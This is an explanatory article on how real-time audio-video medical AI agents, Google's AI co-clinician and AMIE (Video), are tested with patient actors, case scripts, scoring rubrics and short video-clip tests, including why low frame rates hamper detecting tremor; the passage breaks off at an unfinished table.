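# Evaluating real-time audio-video AI agents in medicine: visual cues, physical examination and safety escalation

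## Live video consultations by AI and how they are tested

A real-time audio-video medical agent is an AI system that holds a spoken consultation with a patient over a video call. It processes the patient's voice and video, asks questions, and can guide the patient through parts of a physical examination, such as raising an arm or pressing on the abdomen. Google presented two research systems of this kind in 2026. Google DeepMind's AI co-clinician came in the spring, and a video version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which had previously worked mostly by text chat, followed in August.

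Most evidence on how well these systems work comes from two studies, both funded by Alphabet, Google's parent company. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026; the co-clinician study) tested AI co-clinician on 20 cases. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026; the AMIE video study) tested AMIE (Video) on 100. In both studies, the AI systems and primary care physicians (PCPs) each tried to diagnose people who were acting out written cases, not real patients.

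In one of the 20 cases, a construction worker called Chris complains of upper back pain after lifting plywood. His actual injury is a tear of the supraspinatus, a shoulder muscle that helps raise the arm. The person playing Chris was told to point vaguely at the upper back and to admit only when pressed that lifting the arm made the pain worse. In a recorded consultation, AI co-clinician moved on from the back and guided him through the "empty-can" test, in which the patient holds the arm out, thumb down as if emptying a can, and tries to lift it against resistance. At home, a water bottle can provide the weight. The test brought out pain and weakness, which fit a rotator cuff injury. *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician* (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026), which announced the system, highlights this examination as one of the system's successes.

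A rater could give credit for suspecting a shoulder problem, choosing this test, wording the instruction so that a layperson could follow it, seeing the arm struggle, or making the diagnosis. An agent could do some of these and fail at others. It could also guess that the arm was weak, since a doctor would expect weakness in this case whether or not the camera showed any. Shah and colleagues wrote a scoring sheet for the case with five examination items, including the empty-can test, and scored each from 0 to 2. A 2 means that the clinician adapted the examination to video, observed properly and stated the findings clearly. A 0 means that the clinician did no examination or attempted one that only works in person. Because one score covers the choice of test, the instruction and the observation, a reader can't tell from a 1 which of them went wrong.

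### What a camera and a microphone add

In a text chat, the patient has to put everything into words. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) describes this as "a process that discards diagnostic information". Shah and colleagues give the example of someone with a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition, who may be struggling to breathe but not mention it in the chat, whereas a doctor on a video call would see it at once.

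Signs like that, which a clinician can notice without asking the patient to do anything, are called unevoked signs. They include a limp, a flushed face and a look of distress. Evoked signs appear only when the clinician asks for a movement or a test, as Chris's weakness did. The microphone also picks up coughing, hoarseness, sentences broken up by breathlessness, and the slow or flat speech that can go with depression.

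The distinction affects scoring because a rater can see from the recording that a clinician never asked for the empty-can test, but can't tell whether a clinician who never mentions a limp missed it or noticed it without saying so. Video also allows errors that are unlikely in text, such as mistaking pain on the left side of the abdomen for pain on the right.

Text-based tests avoid most of this. If a written case says "the patient winces", the system doesn't have to notice the wince, and nobody has to get a patient into the right position in front of a laptop. Shah and colleagues argue that text-based tests can overestimate a system's ability for this reason.

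A correct diagnosis, however, is weak evidence that an agent saw anything in the video. Nagda and colleagues cite studies from 1975 and 1992 in which the patient's history alone was enough to diagnose most outpatients correctly, and the physical examination changed the diagnosis in only a few. Good questions can often make up for a missed sign. Nagda and colleagues suggest that seeing the patient may matter most when what the patient says conflicts with what the video shows, for instance when a patient names one medicine while holding up the bottle of another. Both teams scored examination separately from diagnosis, and those scores are better evidence of what the video contributed.

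### Talker, Planner and Perception agent

A patient on a call expects an answer within a few seconds, but careful clinical reasoning takes longer, so AI co-clinician divides the work between two language-model agents. The Talker speaks with the patient and reacts in real time to what it hears and sees. The Planner works in the background, tracking the symptoms so far, the diagnoses still being considered and what is left to do, and sends the Talker guidance. Karthikesalingam and colleagues also have the Planner check, for safety, that the Talker stays within clinical bounds.

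A case of myasthenia gravis, a disease in which muscles tire with use, shows what the Planner contributes. The agent asked the patient to hold both arms out, but the patient did so too briefly to detect fatigue. The Planner kept the goal open, and the agent then asked for a full 30 seconds, during which the arms began to drift.

AMIE (Video) has a third part, a Perception agent, which lists clinically relevant details from the audio and video and keeps the list for the rest of the call. The Talker composes each reply from the full dialogue but only the last five seconds of video, so it needs the list for earlier observations, such as a dry cough in the first minute. The Planner updates its goals at most once every ten seconds, and the Talker replies using the latest notes available without waiting for an update. The older design ran the Planner and Talker in sequence, which kept patients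 waiting. In simulated conversations, Nagda and colleagues measured a mean of 21.4 seconds per turn for that design and 2.6 seconds for AMIE (Video).

Some of this engineering affects what a score means, because raters hear only the Talker. The Perception agent can list a sign that never comes up in the conversation, or the Planner can call for the right test and the Talker can explain it badly. These failures can affect the patient in the same way, but an engineer would fix them in different parts of the system.

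AMIE's Talker also relies on sound to decide when to speak. It replies after the patient has spoken and then fallen silent, and it cannot interrupt in response to something on camera. If a patient lifts the wrong arm, AMIE has to wait for its turn to say so, whereas a physician who sees the mistake can point it out immediately.

After each call in the AMIE video study, AMIE and the physicians filled in the same questionnaire, listing up to ten possible diagnoses, the cues they had noticed, and a plan for tests and treatment. Because no patient was waiting, AMIE wrote several drafts and combined them. Part of its score was based on this form rather than on anything it told the patient.

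### Examining clinicians with actors

Medical schools have worked for half a century on how to mark a consultation fairly. In the traditional clinical examination, a pair of examiners tested a student on a few patients in a ward. Much depended on which patients the student was given, and some examiners marked harder than others. In 1975 Harden, who headed clinical medical education at the University of Dundee, described an alternative, the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE). According to *The Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* (2013), a guide for medical educators, the OSCE has since become widespread in undergraduate and postgraduate training.

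Harden's students moved round a series of stations, spending five minutes at each. At one they might examine a patient's pulse and heart while an examiner ticked off a list of actions, such as feeling the pulse in both arms and sitting the patient up to listen. At the next they answered questions about what they had found. They could not go back, so they could not use the questions as hints about what to look for. The examiners agreed on the list and the marks beforehand, and could also grade the student's general proficiency on a five-point scale. Both AI studies still pair a detailed checklist with an overall judgement.

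The patient at a station could be an actor. StatPearls' *Standardized Patient Assessment Of Learners In Medical Simulation* credits the neurologist Howard Barrows with introducing this method in the 1960s to assess third-year medical students. Real patients get tired of repeating the same story to many students and begin to tell it differently. Ferrell's *Clinical performance assessment using standardized patients* defines a standardised patient as someone taught to portray a problem "in a way that does not vary from student to student".

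Ferrell distinguishes short OSCE stations, which each test one skill, from simulated encounters, which are longer and fewer per candidate. The AI studies call their consultations OSCEs, but these are closer to simulated encounters, since the clinician has to take a case from the first complaint to a plan. Ferrell also names the two most likely causes of unreliable scores: the raters, and that someone who does well on one case may do badly on the next. A test with 100 cases is clearly less affected by the second cause than one with 20.

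For their overall ratings both teams drew on PACES, the Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills, a set of criteria from the examining of physicians in Britain. Each item is a question with a five-point scale and a description at either end. On how clearly the doctor explained things, for example, a 1 stands for using jargon. Shah and colleagues adapted PACES for video calls and named the result TelePACES. It has sixteen items:

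- five on taking the history (the presenting complaint, a review of the body's systems, past illnesses, family history and medication)
- five on explaining (accurately, clearly, with structure, comprehensively and professionally)
- one each on the list of possible diagnoses and the management plan
- three on the patient's concerns, the patient's understanding, and empathy
- one on the patient's welfare

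No item in TelePACES covers the physical examination or what the camera showed. Shah and colleagues say that TelePACES covers screening for red flags, the symptoms and signs that suggest a dangerous condition, but no item mentions them. The closest is the welfare item, whose lowest score includes putting the patient's safety at risk. An agent could skip the empty-can test, miss the weakness and still get most of the marks, so nearly all the co-clinician study's evidence on examination and red flags comes from its case-specific scoring rubrics.

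Educators began adapting the OSCE to telemedicine before the pandemic. Sartori, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *The TeleHealth OSCE*, noted that training programmes did not routinely teach the skills a virtual visit needs, and in 2019 they added a telemedicine case to a multi-station OSCE for residents (doctors in specialist training). Nagda and colleagues took two rating items from this work. Raters score, from "very poor" to "excellent", how far the doctor used live video to gather information (an item Nagda and colleagues reworded) and how far the doctor partnered with the patient to carry out a physical examination (which they left unchanged). These items cover most of what is missing from TelePACES, but because they record only broad impressions, they don't show which sign a doctor missed.

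Later examinations for students tested more practical skills. In one described in *Training future clinicians in telehealth competencies*, the actor began the call with the microphone muted, and the student had to notice and explain how to unmute it. A second case, of low back pain, required the student to ask about red flags and to check movement and strength over Zoom. The AI studies adopted the online OSCE, but the review *Assessment methods and the validity and reliability of measurement tools* found very little literature on it, compared with an abundance on the in-person version.

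### The two studies side by side

| | Co-clinician study | AMIE video study |
|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2026 | August 2026 |
| Cases | 20, written by physicians at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and at Stanford | 100, written by a Canadian organisation that prepares OSCEs and checked by US physicians |
| Arms | AI co-clinician; the same system without its Planner; OpenAI's GPT-Realtime; PCPs | AMIE (Video); AMIE (Text); PCPs on video |
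| Consultations | 120 | 300 |
| Patient actors | 10 internal medicine residents | 15 professional actors |
| PCPs consulting | 3 | 10 |
| Who scored | The resident who had just played the patient | 20 other PCPs, plus the actors on their own experience |
| Case-specific rubric | Seven domains, each item scored 0 to 2 | Five domains, 20 points in all |
| General ratings | TelePACES | PACES and other communication scales, diagnosis and management items, two telehealth items |

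The co-clinician consultations took place between October 2025 and February 2026. A resident played each case four times, once per arm and in random order, and a second resident did the same for ten of the cases, for a total of 120 consultations. Shah and colleagues chose residents because showing the signs of many different diseases convincingly takes medical knowledge. The residents also scored each consultation straight after the call. This has a precedent in Harden's examination, where a doctor unknown to the students could both play the patient and mark the history-taking. With this arrangement, each score depends on one resident's acting as well as that resident's judgement.

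The residents did not know which of the three AI systems they were talking to, but they could tell when they were talking to a physician. GPT-Realtime was at a disadvantage because it could not take in continuous video. Shah and colleagues let it request still frames from the camera, which was the closest they could get to continuous video.

Nagda and colleagues separated acting from clinical scoring. Their actors played the patients and rated the consultation only from a patient's perspective. Physicians gave the clinical scores after watching the recording and reading the transcript and the questionnaire. The same evaluator scored all three versions of a case in random order without being told which was which, although AMIE's synthetic voice would have identified it. The 30 physicians that Nagda and colleagues report include these 20 evaluators and the 10 who conducted consultations.

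The actors never saw a face in either study. AI co-clinician and AMIE had no avatar, so the researchers hid the physicians as well. In the AMIE video study, the physicians were asked to switch their cameras off. This makes the comparison more even, but it also makes the physicians' consultations less like normal video visits.

Overall, AI scored lower than physicians in the co-clinician study but higher than physicians in the AMIE video study three months later. The second system may well be better, but the scores can't establish that because the studies also used different cases, actors, raters and physicians.

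Live consultations are slow to arrange, so AMIE (Video)'s developers relied on automated tests while building it. They collected 500 short scenes, some acted by team members and others cut from YouTube and Reddit videos. In a typical scene, a patient raises the right hand and asks what the agent can see. An auto-rater, a language model with a scoring sheet, marked the reply. They also ran whole consultations with an AI playing the patient, using the 20 cases from the co-clinician study. The simulated patient spoke aloud, but its visible signs were described in captions. Palepu and Schaekermann give an example from a Parkinson's case, in which the patient holds up a page of cramped, tiny handwriting. Such a caption tests whether the agent knows what to do with the finding, but not whether it can spot it. Nagda and colleagues used these tests to compare versions of their system, and say that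 they cannot replace a randomised study with human actors, physicians and evaluators.

Each score from the live consultations depends on a chain of steps, as the shoulder case shows. Physicians write a case in which a complaint about the back hides a shoulder injury, and an actor has to feign the same weakness in every arm of the study. During the consultation, the AI or physician either asks for the empty-can test or doesn't. The rubric fixes which parts of the encounter earn points, and a rater decides whether the attempt earns a 1 or a 2. The AI's total can then be compared with a physician's. An error in an early step can affect that comparison. If the actor forgets to feign the weakness, an agent that reports normal strength loses marks even though it described the video correctly.

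## Writing the cases: what can be shown, what must be asked for

A case for a patient actor has a script, which covers what the actor says and does, and an answer key, which lists the diagnosis and the actions that earn points. The clinician never sees the answer key. Medical schools write both from standard forms. The University of Vermont's *Patient Centered Standardized Patient Case Writing Outline* (2025), for example, has fields for the patient's opening words, posture at the start of the visit, responses to particular movements, and diagnosis with supporting findings. Shah and colleagues used a similar template that also covered examinations a patient can perform at home and thresholds for sending the patient to an emergency department.

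Nagda and colleagues published one of their cases in full. The patient has gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining.

### The gastritis case

Maria Lopez is a 38-year-old office administrator in New York. At the start of the call, the actor playing her volunteers that she has had a dull ache in her upper stomach for about a week, with nausea and some burping. She adds that the ache seems worse after she eats and is starting to worry her.

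Maria mentions other facts only if the clinician asks. The ache burns, coffee and spicy food make it worse, and antacids help a little. She has also taken ibuprofen almost every day for two weeks because of a sore knee. Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining, so her use of it best explains her illness, but a clinician who never asks about medicines may not learn of it.

Actor templates often list the two sets of facts separately. CSTAR's *Information for Standardized Patient*, a Canadian form, has one heading for information "offered spontaneously" and another for information "hidden until asked directly". Shah and colleagues also tied each withheld fact to a decision the clinician has to make, such as ruling out a danger or choosing the next step.

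An actor can unintentionally reveal a fact that the clinician is supposed to ask for. One of Maria's questions is whether she can safely keep taking ibuprofen, and the script doesn't set a time for asking it. If the actor asks early, the clinician learns the most useful fact in the case without having to ask. Shah and colleagues acted out their cases before the study to find unintended cues like this, and to check that reasonable questions and a remote examination could uncover all the essential information.

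The script also needs answers to questions about symptoms Maria doesn't have. Emory University advises case authors to leave these out, because its actors answer "no" to anything the script doesn't cover. Maria's script includes them: no black stools, no trouble swallowing, no weight loss, no fever. But it has no line about anaemia, which the scoring sheet mentions as a red flag.

Maria answers some questions with gestures. Asked where it hurts, she points just below the breastbone. Asked about food, she rubs her stomach and says the pain comes about half an hour after a meal. Her script has no response to pressing on the abdomen, although a clinician might well ask her to do that. The shoulder case from the co-clinician study does include examination findings. Chris's neck and spine are normal, and raising the arm himself hurts, but the arm has its full range when someone else moves it.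 That pattern suggests an injured muscle or tendon rather than a stiff joint. Without these instructions, an actor would have to make up a response to each test and might give the next clinician a different one.

The answer key lists gastritis as the probable diagnosis, with peptic ulcer and functional dyspepsia (indigestion without a visible cause) as plausible alternatives. Shah and colleagues required each case to include a few dangerous alternatives that a clinician can exclude only by asking specific questions. In Chris's case these are a heart attack and a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. Either can cause upper back pain, so the clinician has to ask about chest pain and heart disease even though lifting plywood seems to explain the pain.

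The last part is the escalation threshold, the point at which the patient needs more urgent care. Maria needs urgent tests only if she has red flags now, develops them later or gets worse. Otherwise she should have a follow-up in two to four weeks, and sending her straight to an emergency department would be a mistake.

Nagda and colleagues divide the case's 20 points as follows. Evaluators can also give half marks.

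| Domain | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| History | 6 | One each for asking about onset, duration and location; what makes the pain better or worse; other symptoms; medicines; red flags; past illness and family history |
| Perception and examination | 4 | One each for seeing correctly where Maria points; assessing visible discomfort; checking for fatigue and pallor; noting that she is not in severe distress |
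| Clinical reasoning | 4 | Two each for recognising likely gastritis, possibly caused by painkillers; ruling out urgent conditions |
| Treatment | 4 | One each for stopping or reducing ibuprofen; starting a drug that lowers stomach acid; advice on diet; a follow-up plan |
| Communication | 2 | One each for explaining the probable cause; reassurance and instructions for home |

Some of the points in the table depend on others. A clinician who never learns about the ibuprofen loses the point for asking about medicines, and probably also the points for stopping the drug and explaining the cause. They may also lose part of the credit for the diagnosis, so failing to ask one question could lose them as many as five points. The four perception points have little effect on the rest, and a clinician who saw nothing could still earn 16 points.

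One item is also hard to satisfy as written. It gives two points for ruling out urgent conditions, including an ulcer, but the answer key lists an ulcer as a plausible alternative. Asking questions over video can show that an ulcer is less likely but can't exclude it. If a clinician accurately tells Maria this, the evaluator has to decide whether to award the points.

### Evoked and unevoked signs

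The script determines whether a sign is evoked (shown only on request) or unevoked (shown unprompted). Maria's actor speaks in a slightly tired tone and occasionally holds her upper abdomen while describing the discomfort. Both signs are unevoked because the actor shows them whatever the clinician asks. Pointing below the breastbone is evoked. If the script had the actor start the call with a hand pressed to that spot, the location of the pain would be unevoked.

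One disease can produce both kinds of sign. In the co-clinician study's case of dermatomyositis, which inflames the skin and muscles, the patient has raised patches over the knuckles that a clinician can see without asking for a test. Weakness in the upper arms and thighs shows only when the clinician asks the patient to lift both arms overhead and stand up from a chair.

Unevoked signs are hard to score. Emory University advises authors to avoid checklist items for "inspection" because an observer can't easily tell whether a student is inspecting something or merely looking. At least three of Maria's four perception items are of this kind. The item for fatigue and pallor has a further problem because the actor can sound tired but can't turn pale.

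Shah and colleagues also use "unevoked" in a second sense, to describe dangerous symptoms that the patient has not mentioned. They list the omission of these "unevoked" red flags among the system's weaknesses. In the depression case, for example, AI co-clinician did not screen properly for self-harm. Thoughts of self-harm usually stay hidden until someone asks about them, so they would count as evoked under the definition used for physical signs. "Unvolunteered red flag" is a clearer name.

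Unevoked signs and unvolunteered red flags test different abilities. An agent catches an unevoked sign by noticing something already on the screen or in the patient's voice, but to catch an unvolunteered red flag it has to know which dangers go with the complaint and ask about them. A text-only system could in principle find every unvolunteered red flag in a set of cases and miss every unevoked sign. Better video processing would therefore not fix the failure in the depression case, just as a longer list of safety questions would not help an agent see a limp. Some dangers, such as shortness of breath, can be found by either looking or asking.

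### What a camera can show

Before writing tests for AMIE (Video), family and internal medicine physicians on Nagda's team listed the signs and examinations that might come up in a video consultation. They drew on textbooks and existing guides to examining patients remotely, and graded each item by how feasible it is to assess over an ordinary video call. The grade also determines what a good agent should do.

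| Feasibility | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| High: ordinary video usually shows it with little set-up | The patient points to a knee | Name the body part and get the side right from the patient's point of view |
| Moderate: needs good light, framing or sound, or the patient's help | Tenderness when the patient presses on the abdomen | Coach the patient to press safely, locate the pain and state any uncertainty |
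| Low: unreliable without a close-up image, a trained helper, equipment or an in-person visit | Rebound tenderness, a pain that comes when a hand pressing on the abdomen lets go | Be cautious and recognise the limits of the call |
| Not feasible: ordinary video can't show it | Heart and lung sounds heard through a stethoscope | Say that it can't assess them, and recommend an in-person or device-assisted examination if one is needed |

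At the lowest level, then, the agent should say that it can't assess the sign. A scoring sheet that gives points only for findings would penalise that answer, so the case writer has to add an item for it. Maria's sheet has no such item. Nagda and colleagues planned to cover this level with separate boundary tests, and did not list the acted consultations as evidence for it.

The grades depend on conditions. Pallor, for instance, is graded between high and moderate, but how well it shows depends on the lighting and the patient's skin tone. An agent that confidently reports pallor in a dim room has made an error even if the patient is pale. The list therefore also includes things an agent should do to get a better picture, such as asking the patient to turn on a light or move the camera closer. Like an examination, these require the agent to ask the patient to do something, but they test whether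 the agent detects that its view is poor.

### What an actor can show

Besides being feasible, a sign has to be actable, meaning that an actor can portray it realistically. Jaundice, a yellowing of the skin and eyes, may be easy to see on a good video call, but a healthy actor can't produce it. A limp, a tremor or a wince is both visible and actable.

Nagda and colleagues restricted their 100 cases to actable conditions and left out several areas of medicine for this and other reasons:

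- dermatology, because actors have little ability to show skin disease
- obstetrics and cases involving the breasts or genitals, because these are sensitive body parts for actors
- children and hospital inpatients
- routine follow-up of chronic disease and annual check-ups, because they offer little to diagnose

Palepu and Schaekermann acknowledge that limiting the cases to conditions that actors could portray omits important illnesses in which seeing or hearing the patient would affect the diagnosis. Casting limited the cases further. The actors were aged 20 to 75, with a median in the thirties, and Nagda and colleagues found it hard to portray severe heart disease and other illnesses that mostly affect older people.

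Under the feasibility list, an agent should avoid requests that invade a patient's privacy. A patient with groin pain would be a natural test of this, but leaving out intimate examinations excludes many such patients.

Medical schools have ways around some of these limits. The University of Vermont's form has a space for make-up and instructions for applying it. Emory University allows up to three "abnormal findings" cards per case. When a student performs an examination correctly, the actor hands over a card describing what the student would have found. An actors' manual from Memorial University (2016) describes "Teaching Patients" who have real medical histories and physical symptoms. It also mentions actors as young as 12, so cases can include at least older children. The University of Aberdeen's *Guidance on how to write an OSCE question* allows stations where students interpret a photograph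 without an examiner present.

Not all of these methods are suitable for testing an AI system's vision. An actor who holds a findings card up to the camera gives the system the sign in words, which is the weakness of text-based tests that live video was meant to fix. Make-up and real patients avoid this problem, but make-up has to look realistic through a laptop camera, and a real patient's condition may change between consultations.

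Nagda and colleagues used automated tests to cover signs that actors can't reproduce. Of the 500 short scenes in these tests, 283 came from videos of real patients. To one clip of a reddened eye, they added a synthetic voice asking the doctor what they noticed. This tests whether the system can see the redness, but the question also reveals that there is something to see. AMIE (Video) scored 75% on the skin scenes and 59% over the whole set, so there is no clear sign that leaving dermatology out of the acted cases inflated its results on them.

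The co-clinician study did include skin disease. AI co-clinician recognised the band-like distribution of a shingles rash, and Shah and colleagues credit it with identifying the knuckle patches of dermatomyositis "via direct visual inspection". The residents playing these patients had neither disease. Shah and colleagues say the lesions may not have been fully realistic, but don't report how the residents showed them.

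That detail affects what the result means. If the resident wore make-up and kept the hands in view, the system detected a sign that nobody had pointed out. If the resident held a photograph up to the camera, the system classified a picture that someone had already singled out as important, which is easier. If the resident described the rash aloud, the system may not have needed vision. A sentence on the method used in each case, or a still frame from the recording, would show which of these happened.

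### Which patients to include

Shah and colleagues chose illnesses in which a visible or audible cue is critical to the diagnosis. Karthikesalingam and colleagues describe the scenarios as "specifically designed to require proactive auditory and visual reasoning". This makes sense for a first test of whether a system can see and hear, because 20 ordinary complaints might include very few useful signs. But the scores don't estimate how the system would do with a typical day's patients. Shah and colleagues also note that the selection may favour anyone who can see the patient over a text-only system, which they did not test.

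Nagda and colleagues chose a wider range of cases, covering five areas: heart and lungs; abdomen; head, eyes, ears, nose and throat; neurology and psychiatry; and muscles and joints. They included opportunities to observe and examine, but did not try to make the cases impossible to solve by text. In Maria's case, for example, a good set of typed questions would lead to the same diagnosis. Consistent with this, AMIE (Video) put the correct diagnosis first in 91% of cases and AMIE (Text) in 90%. The cases can therefore show whether an agent observes and examines well, but they are of little use for measuring how much video improves diagnosis when the answer depends on it.

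Both studies concentrated on new complaints. Emory University recommends this because students can't convincingly pretend to know a patient they have never met. This focus leaves untested whether an agent would notice that a patient looks thinner or walks more slowly than at the last visit.

In ordinary practice, many people call about a problem that has already gone away. The co-clinician study had no patients like this. Shah and colleagues describe them as an important control group for judging whether a system's confidence is well calibrated. When every case contains a disease, an agent that always suspects one, always finds a sign and always orders tests has few chances to be wrong.

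In each of their five areas, Nagda and colleagues added two cases in which the complaint had resolved and there was no disease to find. A good consultation in these cases means accepting that the examination is normal and not ordering tests or treatment without a reason. The ten cases are a useful start, but the main results average them with the other 90, so an agent that scored zero on all ten would lose at most ten percentage points. The closest published measure is the evaluators' judgement of whether a plan avoided inappropriate investigations, which also covers all 100 cases. AMIE (Video) scored 88% on it and the physicians 79%, a difference that could be due to chance. Separate scores for the ten resolved complaints would show more directly whether AMIE can recognise that a patient is well.

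## Scoring what the agent notices without asking

A full consultation is a poor test of noticing, because a clinician may notice a sign without mentioning it, and the actor playing the patient may forget to show it. Shah and colleagues write that AI co-clinician's examination of patients, especially for unevoked signs, "lagged considerably behind other abilities". But their physical-examination score combines unevoked signs with guided tests, so it doesn't measure noticing alone.

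The 500 short scenes that Nagda and colleagues used while developing AMIE (Video) measure noticing more directly. They call these "single-turn" tests and compare them to unit tests, which check one piece of a program at a time. Each test plays a fixed conversation up to a chosen moment, and the agent then gives one reply. This way, no actor can vary the case between runs, and the agent's earlier replies can't change what it sees.

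### How a single-turn test works

Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, drafted scenes for the signs on the team's list that a healthy person can act. A language model and clinicians removed the scenes that nobody could act, and 24 team members performed the rest, producing 217 clips. The other 283 tests use the clips of real patients.

In one test, a video clip shows a patient with visible difficulty moving. The agent receives the conversation so far, which is the same on every run, and watches the clip. In a good reply, the agent shows that it noticed the difficulty and asks a useful follow-up question, for example about the patient's walking or what the pain feels like. An auto-rater scores the reply from 0 to 1. The team ran every test four times on each version of the system because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

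A middling score on this test is hard to interpret. An agent could ask a sensible question about pain because the patient had already mentioned it, without seeing anything wrong with the movement. Other tests give credit for noticing alone. When a patient coughs abruptly, the agent can pass by recognising the cough in its internal reasoning, even if its reply doesn't mention it. That is useful to an engineer, but it doesn't help the patient if the agent never mentions the cough.

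The complete system averaged 59%, against 42% for the Talker alone. Nearly all the improvement came from the Perception agent, which raised the average to 58%. It helped most with signs that can be seen by looking carefully at the picture. Scores for a swollen or misshapen abdomen rose from 33% to 88%, and for eyelid problems from 56% to 91%. The Planner helped more where the agent had to reason about a movement, such as unsteady walking (32% to 54%) or a stiff joint (50% to 65%).

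The complete system's scores varied widely by type of sign. The right-hand column is a rough guide to whether a still picture would be enough.

| What the clip tests | Score | Does one still frame usually show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pain behaviour, such as wincing or guarding a body part | 88% | Yes |
| Skin | 75% | Yes |
| Muscles and joints | 70% | Partly |
| Environment and set-up, such as lighting and framing | 46% | Yes, except for sound |
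| Communication and behaviour | 44% | Partly |
| Affect: mood and how the patient expresses it | 29% | Partly |
| Tremor | 24% | No |
| Nystagmus, a rhythmic involuntary movement of the eyes | 3% | No |

These percentages are average marks from an auto-rater, so 59% doesn't mean the system saw 59% of the signs. Clinicians refined the marking instructions for 200 of the tests, and an automated review covered the rest. With 500 clips covering so many signs, some groups must be small, and the gap between affect and tremor may mean little. The team also tested only AI systems on the clips. Without physicians' scores for comparison, it's unclear whether the 3% on nystagmus reflects the system's limits or, at least in part, clips too blurred to judge.

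### Tremor at one frame a second

The agent may score badly on tremor and nystagmus because it has to compare several frames taken in quick succession to see them. Following a movement that repeats *f* times a second requires more than 2*f* frames a second. With fewer, a slower movement would fit the frames equally well.

Suppose a hand trembles 5 times a second in front of a camera that takes 1 frame a second. The hand completes exactly five cycles between frames, so every frame shows it in the same position and it looks still. At 5.2 cycles a second, the hand is a fifth of a cycle further along in each frame, so it appears to sway slowly, once every five seconds. The apparent frequency is the difference between the true frequency and the nearest multiple of the frame rate, here 5.2 − (5 × 1) = 0.2 cycles a second.

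Typical tremors are much too fast for such a camera. *The Molecular Neuroimaging of Tremor* gives 4–6 cycles a second for the resting tremor of Parkinson's disease and 5–8 for essential tremor, which appears mainly when the patient uses the arms or holds them up. Another review, *Tremor*, gives essential tremor a wider range of 4–12. Orthostatic tremor, a rare shaking of the legs on standing, is faster still, and *Clinical and Electrophysiological Heterogeneity of Orthostatic Tremor* cites a traditional range of 13–18. *Tremor-Suppression Orthoses for the Upper Limb* puts most everyday voluntary movement below 2 cycles a second.

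| Movement | Cycles a second | Frames a second needed |
|---|---|---|
| Most everyday voluntary movement | Below 2 | Up to 4 |
| Parkinsonian resting tremor | 4–6 | More than 8–12 |
| Essential tremor | 4–12 | More than 8–24 |
| Orthostatic tremor | 13–18 | More than 26–36 |

Google's public documentation gives a much lower rate. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, specifies 1 frame a second for the Live API, the service through which developers stream video to Gemini models, and warns that this makes it unsuitable for analysing "fast-changing video". The sample code in Google Cloud's *Send audio and video streams* sends a frame, then waits one second before capturing the next. At that rate, the frames can only follow a movement that takes more than two seconds per cycle, and even the slowest tremor in the table is eight times too fast. An ordinary webcam records about 30 frames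 a second, so a physician on a good connection can easily see a parkinsonian tremor.

AMIE runs on Google's Project Astra infrastructure and may use a different frame rate, which Nagda and colleagues don't state. If it is 1 frame a second, the Talker's five-second view contains about five frames, and a typical parkinsonian tremor completes 25 cycles in that time. The Perception agent looks at a longer stretch of video, but more frames at the same spacing leave the same ambiguity. Real tremors are somewhat irregular and a moving hand can blur, so some evidence of shaking would remain in the frames, which might be why tremor scored 24% and not zero.

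Frame rate probably doesn't fully explain why the agent misses nystagmus. The eyes fill only a small part of the picture and each movement is slight, so the agent may also lack visual detail. A fairly simple test would be to run the same clips at 1, 10 and 30 frames a second. If the tremor score rises sharply and the nystagmus score doesn't, the two problems need different fixes.

Higher frame rates are technically possible. When hengtime asked for faster sampling on Google's developer forum (*Any plans to increase FPS?*), one reply said that the Gemini API could now take up to 60 frames a second at varying cost, though another described the feature as unfinished. PPC Land (2026) reports a September release that lets some Gemini models choose which parts of a video file to inspect. This works on files, so an agent could perhaps record the patient's outstretched hands for ten seconds and study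 the recording closely while the conversation continues. Neither medical team describes trying this.

Slow signs are much less affected. A patient who holds a sore abdomen usually does so for several seconds, and the agent needs only one clear picture of it. This fits the 88% for pain behaviour. GPT-Realtime had a different disadvantage because it had to request each frame before it could detect any visual sign.

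The low score for affect needs another explanation, because a sad expression can last for minutes and the Live API takes 16,000 audio samples a second, which is ample for tone of voice. The marking may be part of the problem. AMIE's developers want it to avoid over-interpreting normal, cultural or neurodivergent differences in behaviour, but a cautious reply could lose marks if the scoring sheet requires the agent to call the patient depressed.

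### The right place on the correct side

A patient pointing to a sore spot is easy to see, but the agent still has to identify the spot. In the co-clinician study's pancreatitis case, the actor gestured to the area around the navel. AI co-clinician took this to be the epigastric region, which is higher up, just below the breastbone. Shah and colleagues found that the mistake affected its later questions. A single misreading can therefore lower scores for history and reasoning as well as for examination.

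The agent may also confuse the patient's left and right. When a patient faces the camera, their right hand appears on the left of the picture, unless the video software mirrors the image. If no writing is in view, the agent may be unable to tell whether the image is mirrored, so it should get full credit for asking, "Is that your right knee?" In the AMIE video study, one evaluator reported that a patient had moved the left knee instead of the right and that AMIE didn't remark on it.

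Scores for left and right also mean something different from scores for body parts. An agent that never looks at the picture will name the correct side about half the time, so a score of 50% would not show that it used the picture. A body part is harder to guess at random, but the agent can often infer it from the conversation, since a patient who complains of knee pain is probably pointing at a knee.

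One remedy would be to show the agent each clip twice, once as recorded and once flipped horizontally, and give credit only if both answers are correct. An agent that always says "right" would score zero, and one that guesses at random would score 25%. This would work only for clips in which nobody mentions the side, since the soundtrack would otherwise not match the flipped picture.

### What a system without video scored

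AMIE (Text) lets us check what the perception and examination items in the AMIE video study measure, because it could neither see nor hear the actors. It should have earned almost nothing for perception, but evaluators gave it 41% of the points, only slightly less than they gave physicians who could see the actors.

| | AMIE (Text) | AMIE (Video) | PCPs on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-specific perception and examination items | 41% | 74% | 47% |
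| General rating: use of live video | 30% | 77% | 51% |
| General rating: partnering with the patient on an examination | 51% | 72% | 39% |

In Maria's gastritis case, for example, the scoring sheet has four perception points, and a text-only agent could plausibly earn two of them by asking ordinary questions.

| Item | What a text-only agent could do | Would it deserve the point? |
|---|---|---|
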